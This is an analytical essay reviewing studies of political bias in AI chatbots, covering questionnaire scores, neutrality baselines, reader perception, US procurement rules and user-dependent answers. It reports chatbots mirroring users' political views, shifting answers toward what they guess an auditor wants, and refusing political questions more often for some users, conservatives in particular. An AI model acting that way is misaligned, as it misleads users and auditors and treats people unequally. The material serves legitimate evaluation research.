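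Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries leaned further right than those of GPT-4o-mini (by 0.005), DeepSeek-V3 (0.004) and a small Qwen model (0.003), on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. These differences were statistically significant but tiny. If the differences across events follow a bell curve, Gemini's summary was further right than GPT-4o-mini's for about 56 percent of events, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

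Because all four models summarized the same articles, the differences between their summaries come from the models. But the study can't show whether Gemini leaned right or the others leaned left, because the centrist articles may have been closer to one side. Comparing them with the left-wing and right-wing articles would have shown where they stood. The quality results don't settle the question either, because Zhang and colleagues report that the summaries most similar to both sides were closer to the right-wing coverage, but then conclude that the better summaries leaned left.

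Embeddings also combine everything about a text. If a summary leaves out a fact from the left-wing article, which is gatekeeping bias, its embedding may move away from that article's, while changing "say" to "claim" might barely move it. The method is therefore better at detecting large differences in content than the subtle differences in wording it seems designed to find.

In another experiment, the same four models labelled news articles as left, centre or right. All four tended to label election articles as further right than they were, while three tended to label articles about race as further left than they were. An auditor therefore can't correct a model grader's slant by adding the same amount to every score.

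### What a Political Compass score measures

Many claims about a model's political "position" come from questionnaires, especially the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers produce two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

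Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much these scores depend on how the researcher asks, in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in total), introductory text, instructions, and ways of ordering and labelling the answers. They repeated the tests with compressed versions of the models and with assigned political roles.

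They also worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. If a model answered at random, its economic scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single test would have roughly a three in ten chance of placing it more than 2 points from the centre. A researcher could mistake that result for a political lean.

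A habit of choosing the first option can also look like an ideology. When "strongly disagree" comes first, always choosing it gives a social score of +4.36, which is clearly authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options and their labels so that such habits would cancel out. A model that answers from habit can then score near zero, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is centrist. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, but its answers pointed left or right equally often, as they would by chance, so it was apparently not responding to the content of the statements.

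Despite the changes in wording, the larger models mostly leaned left and libertarian when averaged over all the combinations, but their exact scores were less stable. Changing the language often shifted them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One introductory text told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this text moved the social score of every model variant tested by 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction.

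A milder score does not necessarily mean different opinions. With no assigned role, the largest Gemma model chose one of the two "strongly" options for 61 percent of the economic statements, and 71 percent of its answers leaned left. When told to be a centrist, it chose those options for only 21 percent of the statements, but 64 percent of its answers still leaned left, so it had mainly replaced strong answers with weaker ones on the same side.

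A claim about a model's political position should include the test conditions and the range of results. For example, a researcher could reasonably say that a model leaned left on average across 300 versions of a test. But if the researcher tested one model in English and another in French, a half-point difference in their scores wouldn't justify saying that one is to the left of the other.

Sakhawat and colleagues found that political scores were highly stable. They ran three questionnaires ten times on each of 26 models, using the same prompt for a given questionnaire every time, and differences between models accounted for about 90 percent or more of the variation in most scores. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion above, because a model can answer one prompt consistently and still answer a reworded version differently.

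Consistent scores may also be mislabeled. In the same study, the Political Compass's social score barely correlated with another questionnaire's measure of attitudes toward authority (0.05), but its correlation with cultural progressivism was −0.64. A model that scores as "libertarian" on the test may therefore be progressive about culture without being especially opposed to state power.

### Why a forced choice may not predict an open answer

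A model answering a questionnaire has to endorse a position, even if it might present both sides and recommend neither when asked the same question in conversation. Suppose a model has to agree or disagree that the state should abolish the death penalty, and gives "agree" a probability of 55 percent. A researcher who records only the most probable answer will get "agree" every time.

The question format can change a model's answer. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which models' answers flipped when the models had to use the multiple-choice format, and changed again with small rewordings or when the models could answer freely. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that models, like people, may tend to agree with whatever statement they read. It therefore also tests open answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots.

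Debevc and colleagues tried a compromise in English, letting each model write a free answer before it picked an option. Compared with direct multiple choice, the scores moved 0.65 points left and 0.72 points toward libertarian, but only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two formats, and the differences could be due to chance. The differences were larger, at 1.91 and 1.54 points, when the Qwen models reasoned at length first. Even this method discards much of an open answer, because qualifying phrases disappear when the model picks an option. More than a quarter of the written explanations contained such phrases, although a simple list of phrases can't distinguish real hedging from ordinary caution.

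Questionnaires also tend to ask about general principles, while users may ask about particular policies. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left. The study then asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, and they sided most often with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. The models still had to take a side when voting, so the difference can't come from being free to avoid one. It may come from the details of the proposals, such as their cost.

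Questionnaire scores also do not reliably predict how a model handles other political tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.065 between models' economic scores and their errors in labelling economic news. Yoo and Shin found that GPT-4o's stated preferences were a poor guide to its news articles.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a practical tool. It accepts that fixed choices don't capture a model's full stance, but says open answers would be too expensive to generate for its experiments, which involve millions of responses. It also cites earlier work by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. This is a good reason to use questionnaires for quick comparisons under identical conditions. But agreement among questionnaires doesn't show that open answers lean the same way, since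 all of them make the model choose from fixed answers.

A more direct test of endorsement is to ask open-ended questions about contested issues, in several wordings, and count the answers that take each side. Suppose 150 of 200 answers take no side, 40 endorse the left and 10 endorse the right. If the model picked sides in the same proportion when forced to choose, 80 percent of its choices would be left-wing. The open-ended test would show the same lean among the answers that take a side, but also that three-quarters of all answers take none. Those 150 answers could still be slanted in tone or word choice, and readers might disagree about which ones are, so the auditor would have to examine them separately.

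## What an unbiased answer is compared with

A length index of zero means an answer is balanced only if the two sides should get equal space. Damião and colleagues used another standard, comparing how often chatbots named each party with the parties' electoral strength. Such a standard is called a baseline, and changing it can change whether the same answer counts as slanted. Suppose a chatbot spends 80 words on abolishing the death penalty and 120 on keeping it, which gives a length index of −0.2. The answer leans right if the baseline is equal space. But if space should follow public opinion and 60 percent of the public want to keep the death penalty, the ideal index is also −0.2 and the answer has no slant.

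An auditor can choose among at least four baselines: equal treatment of both sides, public support, evidence, and acceptance by readers on both sides. The differences between them are easiest to see on the questions of whether to abolish the death penalty, which depends largely on values, and whether humans are warming the climate, which is a matter of fact.

### Equal treatment

Auditors who use matched pairs or the length index normally compare answers with a standard of equal treatment for both sides. This standard suits questions about the death penalty, because an auditor who expected one side to get more space would need a reason, and people on the other side would probably dispute it. Gemini does well by this standard because it presented both sides of nearly every question in the Washington Post's audit.

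An answer about climate change with 100 words on greenhouse gases and 100 on natural causes would also pass, but it would mislead readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall recounts an extreme case from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini's answer left that to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed it.

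Equal treatment also requires a list of sides. If an auditor recognizes three positions on the death penalty (abolish it, keep it for all murders, keep it only for terrorism) and each gets a third of the answer, two-thirds of the text will favour keeping it in some form, compared with half if the auditor recognizes only two positions, abolish it and keep it.

### Public support

Giving each side space in proportion to its support avoids that problem, since splitting a camp in two doesn't increase its total. But the auditor has to choose which population's support to count. An answer that matches opinion in Texas may not match opinion in the United States, let alone in France. The rule also leaves little room for unpopular positions. If 5 percent of a country oppose a war, their case gets ten words in a 200-word answer, which is barely enough to state it.

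Public support is a poor guide to facts. If 30 percent of people doubted that humans are warming the climate, proportional coverage would give their view 60 words of a 200-word answer, whatever the evidence. A successful disinformation campaign would increase that share.

A more modest approach uses public support only to decide which positions to include, then treats those positions equally. The critique *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* similarly excluded questions on which too few Democrats or Republicans backed their side's answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more formal rule for identifying the sides. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views is entitled to representation. With four positions and 1,000 people,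 a group needs at least 250 members. The rule works well for the death penalty, but on climate change it could admit a false claim if a quarter of the public believed it.

### Evidence

The evidence baseline gives the right result on climate change. A chatbot should say that humans are warming the planet, explain how scientists know, and mention doubts only as far as the evidence supports them. If one user asks for the evidence that humans are responsible and another asks for the evidence that they aren't, the first should get a stronger case.

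For the death penalty, evidence can settle only the factual parts of the answer. It doesn't determine how much space retribution should get.

Someone also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for a model to state a conclusion. Hall thinks models should do so when the evidence is overwhelming and present the main perspectives when it is mixed or values conflict, but calls it "enormously difficult" to decide which questions are settled. Stray and colleagues add that people's values affect which sources and methods they trust, so a dispute about facts may really be about whom to believe.

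A model can also go beyond the evidence. Stray and colleagues distinguish asking whether climate change is occurring from asking whether to tax carbon. A chatbot can accurately treat the first question as settled, but if it recommends a carbon tax as though that followed from the science, it has endorsed a policy. People who accept the same science can disagree about the tax because they differ on who should pay or how much to sacrifice for future generations.

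### Acceptance by readers on both sides

The fourth baseline is based on readers' judgement. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that people on opposite sides approve of equally, and as much as possible. Equal approval isn't enough, since a refusal might displease everyone equally. They therefore consider only answers on the "Pareto frontier", those for which no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Among these, the neutral answer has the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂| between the two sides' approval scores.

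To test this definition, Stray and colleagues took ten prompts on each of 20 American issues, nearly all from Reddit posts, and collected eight answers to each prompt. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT wrote the other three: one for each side, and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph from each side. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue. The table shows average approval, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

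| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both sides liked Grok's default answers less than the balanced ones, but the gap in approval between the sides was nearly as small. A test that measured only this gap would rate the two kinds of answer as about equally neutral. The balanced answer best met the definition on 12 of the 20 issues.

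Both sides approved of the balanced answer less than the one on their own side, usually by less than a tenth of the scale. But on abortion, the gap among conservatives was 26 points. Stray and colleagues attribute such large gaps to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant, for example, wrote that school vouchers had no second side.

The 20 issues include the death penalty but, by design, no purely factual questions. On a question such as what causes climate change, the definition could select a worse answer. Suppose a clear statement that humans are responsible scores 0.85 among people who accept this and 0.35 among people who doubt it, while a vague answer that calls the causes "disputed" scores 0.55 and 0.60. The clear answer scores higher with the first group and the vague answer with the second, so both can be on the frontier, but the vague answer has the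 smaller gap between groups. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would push models toward accuracy, but they leave this for future work.

The same two answers can be judged against each of the four baselines. Each answer gives its two sides 100 words and takes no position. The public support column uses the invented figures above, in which 60 percent of the public favors keeping the death penalty and 30 percent doubts human-caused warming.

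| Question | Equal treatment | Public support | Evidence | Acceptance by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should we abolish the death penalty? | Balanced | Slightly too much for abolition | Acceptable if each factual claim is accurate | Probably balanced |
| Are humans warming the climate? | Balanced | Too much for the doubters | Misleading | Unknown |

An answer can be judged by whether it matches the evidence, treats the sides equally, or is acceptable to readers. These standards conflict slightly on the death penalty and seriously on the climate. It therefore seems best to check factual claims against the evidence first, then judge what remains by equal treatment or readers' acceptance. A question such as "Should we ban petrol cars?" needs both steps.

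### How 10,007 Americans judged 24 models

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) measured perceived slant, which is slant as judged by human readers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, people compared anonymous answers head to head and assessed their partisan slant. They made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each, which the researchers averaged to score each model.

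*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. Averaged over everyone, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so any slant that partisans saw in them was presumably small.

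On the death penalty, for example, people judged an answer from an Alibaba model to be left-leaning. It argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither deterrence nor victims' families. People scored one of Gemini's answers as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

Hall writes that when the researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had become the most left-leaning and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. These results suggest that chatbots in 2025 mostly leaned the same way, at least to American readers, so their leans would not cancel out as newspapers' often do.

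Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant, especially Republicans, and rated the answers as better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers more often contained words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". This is encouraging because a company can easily add such an instruction to a system prompt. But the researchers attribute the effect to this more ambivalent wording. A model might therefore sound neutral while still giving one side the better arguments, so an auditor should check the arguments separately.

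Readers' judgements are also expensive to collect. Automated tests such as Anthropic's use a model as the grader instead. Hall reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of Americans who read the same text, which is a reason for caution about these tests.

### Readers who see bias against themselves

The main objection to using readers' judgements is the hostile media phenomenon described earlier, now usually called the hostile media effect. In an experiment published in 1985, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side. Students who knew more about the events saw more bias, so choosing better-informed readers would not solve the problem.

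In the study of chatbots, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant. If people had only been seeing slant against their own side, Democrats would have seen a right-leaning one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall make this point in defence of their study, and add that their topics mostly concern values, so people were probably not mistaking plain facts for slant. In the later results, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models. Hall concludes that partisanship can't entirely explain the perceptions.

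Partisanship could still affect the size of the perceived slant. Suppose Republicans score a model at 0.3 to the left and Democrats score it at 0.1. If partisanship shifts the two groups' scores equally in opposite directions, the true slant is 0.2, halfway between them. Some studies suggest the effect is stronger among conservatives, in which case the true slant would be closer to 0.1. But if Democrats' partisanship makes them see answers as further right than they are, the true slant is at least 0.1, which makes their ratings the strongest evidence in the study.

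Readers also react to where they think a text comes from. Gunther and Schmitt found that partisans saw an article about genetically modified food as hostile when it appeared to be a newspaper story, but not when it appeared to be a student's essay. Hiding the models' names prevents people from judging an answer by the company behind it, but can't remove a general expectation that chatbots lean left.

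Grouping readers by party can also understate how much an answer divides the two sides of an issue. Stray and colleagues found that their participants' views on the death penalty were only weakly related to the general liberal-conservative divide. Suppose 70 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support the death penalty, and an answer pleases 80 percent of supporters but only 40 percent of opponents. It would then please 68 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats, so a 40-point gap between supporters and opponents would appear as a 12-point gap between the parties. Stray and colleagues avoid this by grouping people by their position on each issue.

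Their results still agree with the earlier study's on the main point, since the liberal side approved more of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Grok was close to even overall but leaned toward the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation.

Even a perfect measure of perceived slant would not show whether an answer was right. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". The team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, where people might see even a plain statement of fact as biased.

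### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be neutral, whatever the baseline. Even a moderate view is a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. For example, a chatbot that recommends executing only terrorists has taken a side against both abolitionists and people who want the death penalty for all murderers. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Where the death penalty is law, a chatbot that won't discuss it does nothing to change that. Even the decision to be neutral expresses values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject.

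Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, whether it means having no effect on politics or having no political intent. The effects are too uncertain to measure, and nobody can fully know a developer's intentions.

According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and argued that all three cannot hold at once and that neutrality of effect is impossible. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality of effect would also be undesirable in a chatbot, because a model that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. If a user supports the death penalty only because they believe that courts never convict the innocent, a truthful answer might lead them to oppose it.

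Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, and they propose eight ways to do so. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The table shows the eight approaches applied to a question about the death penalty.

| Level | Technique | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | No answer |
| One answer | Avoidance | Related information, such as how many people the state executed last year |
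| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The case for each reasonable position |
| One answer | Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label that says so |
| One chatbot | Uniform neutrality | Much the same answer, whatever the chatbot knows about the user |
| One chatbot | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's politics |
| One chatbot | System transparency | A description of the chatbot's general lean |
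| All chatbots | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different leans |

Some of these kinds of neutrality conflict. Uniform neutrality rules out adapting an answer to the user's politics, but reflective neutrality requires it, which many researchers would call sycophancy. Neutrality through diversity needs chatbots that lean in different directions, and Americans mostly did not see such a range in 2025. Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what Stray and colleagues' participants approved of, but someone has to decide which positions are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues also warn that this approach can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

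The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing against a claim that a model has no politics at all, but much weaker against attempts to measure bias. Presenting two positions without recommending either is different from recommending a third one halfway between them, even if both choices reflect some values. An auditor can also show that one answer is further from a stated baseline than another without finding an exactly neutral answer.

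### What the American government requires

The United States government requires the language models its agencies buy, but not those that companies offer to the public, to be neutral. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for the models agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful on factual questions, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

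Truth-seeking is essentially the evidence baseline, and an agency could test it by asking questions with known answers. The order gives no baseline for ideological neutrality. It forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements, so a slant that comes accidentally from the training data may not break the rule. It also allows such judgements if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can therefore comply in part by disclosing a slant rather than removing it.

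The order's three examples of bias are of different kinds, so a single test would not detect all of them. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a factual error. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is a one-sided refusal. A third model's answer was that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is an endorsement.

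The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies that want more assurance can also ask for system prompts, training details and bias test results. The guidance gives matched pairs of political prompts as an example of a bias test, but it sets no topics, scoring method or passing mark. If one vendor submitted results from matched pairs and another a questionnaire score, the agency would have no common scale for comparing them. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance is vague partly by design, since the order directed the office to avoid "over-prescription"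 and to let vendors comply in different ways.

Both documents still applied in October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of October 20 calls compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff sample contract language they can adapt. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has moved away from the order's wording. Its new contract clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that, after objections from industry, the agency removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles".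 Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

The clause still covers political bias. The government may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors also have seven days to report any significant change that makes a model's output more biased. Without a baseline, they can't know which changes to report. For example, if an update made a chatbot give less space to people who doubt human-caused warming, its answers would be more biased if the baseline were equal treatment, but less biased if it were the evidence.

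## What the three kinds leave out

The case for dividing a chatbot's political slant into gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias rests on four premises:

1. An answer involves the same three choices as a news report: what to let in, how much room to give it and how to describe it.
2. Each of these choices can lean to one side while the others stay even.
3. An auditor can measure each lean separately.
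4. Each lean has its own cause and its own remedy.

An auditor who checks only for gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias will miss part of the slant if an answer also involves some other choice. If the three kinds always lean the same way, a single measure would be enough. Either problem would undermine the division into three kinds. The premises about measurement and remedies concern how useful that division is, and the one about remedies depends on how developers train their models.

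### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

One way to check whether the three kinds are enough is to compare them with a list based on chatbots' answers rather than on newspapers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts the recurring patterns of bias in answers that the company's models gave to political prompts into five "axes".

The evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which OpenAI took from American party platforms and from cultural debates such as those over gender roles. Each topic has five prompts: a neutral one, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, for example, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt calls immigration an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.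 A version of GPT-5 graded each answer on the five axes and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so zero is not a realistic target. The score also can't show whether a model leans left or right.

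The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced the least objective answers in every model family tested, but this may partly reflect the prompts themselves. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center objects that adding a slant to a question changes the question. The charged liberal prompt on immigration asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, so the model has to explain a policy that the user condemns. The conservative one asks why the country has not adopted a policy that the user wants. Even a fair model would answer the two differently, and one may be harder to answer without taking sides.

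OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT answers and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. Anthropic found that roughly 0.5 percent of American Claude conversations concerned elections or voting. If 0.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers were political, then 0.01 percent of all its answers would be 2 percent of the political ones.

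The table compares OpenAI's axes with the three kinds of press bias.

| OpenAI's axis | What the grader penalizes | Closest press bias |
|---|---|---|
| Political refusals | Declining a political request without a valid reason | Gatekeeping |
| Asymmetric coverage | Omitting a legitimate view, or emphasizing another over it | Gatekeeping if the view is missing, coverage if it gets less room |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | Statement |
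| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | None that fits exactly |
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond correcting facts | None that fits exactly |

The press division is more precise in one respect, because it separates omitting an argument from giving it less room. It also includes the choice of sources, which OpenAI excluded from its evaluation by leaving out web search. And loaded descriptions such as "vengeful supporters", which don't state an opinion as the model's own, clearly fit one of its categories.

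But the two axes about the user, escalation and invalidation, don't fit any of the three kinds. Escalation matters a good deal in practice, since OpenAI found that it was among the most common forms of bias, along with personal opinions and asymmetric coverage. Invalidation and refusals were rare.

### How a chatbot treats the person asking

Suppose one user asks, "Why does the state still murder prisoners?" and another asks, "Why do we coddle killers?" A chatbot that intensifies a user's slant might tell the first that executions are barbaric and the second that lenient courts insult the victims. Both answers show statement bias, but in opposite directions, because each follows the user's slant.

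Invalidation is harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot instead gives both users the same balanced account of the death penalty. The arguments, their length and the description of each side are identical. But the chatbot begins its reply to the first user by remarking that "murder" is inflammatory language, and it doesn't reprimand the second for "coddle".

A newspaper can't single out some of its readers in this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) starts from this difference. It uses the term "speech regime" for the policy that determines whom a chatbot answers and what it tells them, given the topic and the information it has about the user. A newspaper's editorial policy is the limiting case, in which the policy doesn't depend on the user.

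OpenAI's evaluation covers only part of this, because it varies the wording of the question but not the information the model has about the user. It doesn't test, for example, a neutral question about the death penalty from a user who has just spent ten minutes complaining about liberal judges.

### What a model infers about the auditor

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, changed only the description of the person asking. In April 2026, they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiple-choice questions from the Political Compass and two Pew sources. Their main comparison used the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and recorded whether each model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

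| Description of the person asking | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

All six models therefore went from leaning left to leaning right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the shift toward conservatives was eight times as large as the shift toward progressives, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. The difference is smaller in the shares above, which moved 28 to 62 points toward conservatives and 10 to 17 points toward progressives.

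One explanation is a ceiling effect, because a model that already gives the Democratic answer three times out of four has much less room to move left than right. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as evidence of accommodation rather than a fixed ideology, since a model with fixed left-wing views should resist a conservative's cue. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because a correlation of 0.80 among six models falls just short of statistical significance, and a model that starts further left also has to move further to reach the same conservative answer.

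Before each of the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time when given no description of that person, 87 percent for a declared progressive and 19 percent for a declared conservative. When asked to describe the unidentified person, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. An audit may therefore partly record the model's guess about what an auditor wants to hear.

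The size of that part remains unclear. The models placed the imagined researcher at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre. If the left-leaning answers were mainly meant to please an academic, they should have changed when someone else was asking. Introducing the person as a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers to the right, but by less than a tenth as much as introducing a conservative Republican did. Both descriptions still mentioned a survey, so the format may still have suggested a researcher. On this evidence, a standard questionnaire is a reasonable guide to the answers a survey-taker of unknown politics would get, but a very poor one for a declared conservative.

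The wording of the cue also complicates matters, because a model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer the way a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that following instructions probably explains some of the effect. People also rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot by party.

### Ideological mimicry and refusals that depend on the user

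*Framing the Narrative* also tests subtler signals. It defines "ideological mimicry" as a shift in a model's stance toward the political position the conversation suggests, and measures it in ten models on ten topics from the United States, Britain and Australia.

Changing only the vocabulary of a question was enough to produce mimicry. When two versions of a question used different terms for the same thing, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", answers moved toward the side that uses each term. The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs among seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 percent among three closed models. Building a one-sided assumption into the question had a larger average effect, though the model may only have been agreeing with the assumption.

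In another part of the study, a short biography of the user preceded each question. The biographies varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and ideology affected the answers far more than any other trait. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by up to 1.48 points for the other models.

These results don't repeat the asymmetry that Törnberg and Schimmel found. Measured from their answers to a user whose biography said they were politically neutral, six of the eight models in this analysis moved further for liberals than for conservatives. Mistral Large, for instance, moved 0.71 points toward liberals and 0.26 toward conservatives. The two studies used different models, questions and starting points, so each pattern could be correct for its own test. It would be unwise to conclude that chatbots in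 general defer more to conservatives.

The biographies also affected whether a model answered at all:

| Model | Refusals, conservative user | Refusals, liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 21.2% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 refused politically neutral users least often, at 11.9 percent, so disclosing either ideology made a refusal more likely. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4 percent of the time, with little difference between users. The small Llama model's refusals also varied with the user's race, and it refused users described as Indigenous 43 percent of the time.

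The test asked for a rating on a political question, so a user who was refused may have missed only the model's opinion. But a model that gives its opinion to liberals and withholds it from conservatives still treats them unequally. A test for one-sided refusals might not find this, because it varies the side the request takes but not the user. Llama 4 Scout could treat the essays for and against the death penalty alike for any given user and still refuse conservatives more often.

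### How one average hides the difference

Timoneda's experiment is more complete because it records both whether a model takes a position and which one. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six models. In each conversation, the user revealed a political view over several turns of small talk, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for an answer. Two model graders scored each position on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

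Many audits would score a refusal as 5, the midpoint. The table shows why that is a problem, using four imaginary chatbots and equal numbers of liberal and conservative users.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the same middle position with everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agrees with whoever is asking | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Refuses everyone | 5 (refusal) | 5 (refusal) | 5 |
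| Refuses only conservatives | 5 | 5 (refusal) | 5 |

All four chatbots have the same average score. Reporting scores separately for liberals and conservatives would reveal the chatbot that agrees with everyone, but identifying the one that refuses only conservatives requires a separate count of refusals.

The real models came close to several of these types. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position on abortion in all 900 answers. GPT-5.5 nearly always took one, and its average score ranged from 8.40 with strongly liberal users to 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5 percent or less of its answers to any other group. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the reverse pattern, so the direction can differ even between models from one company.

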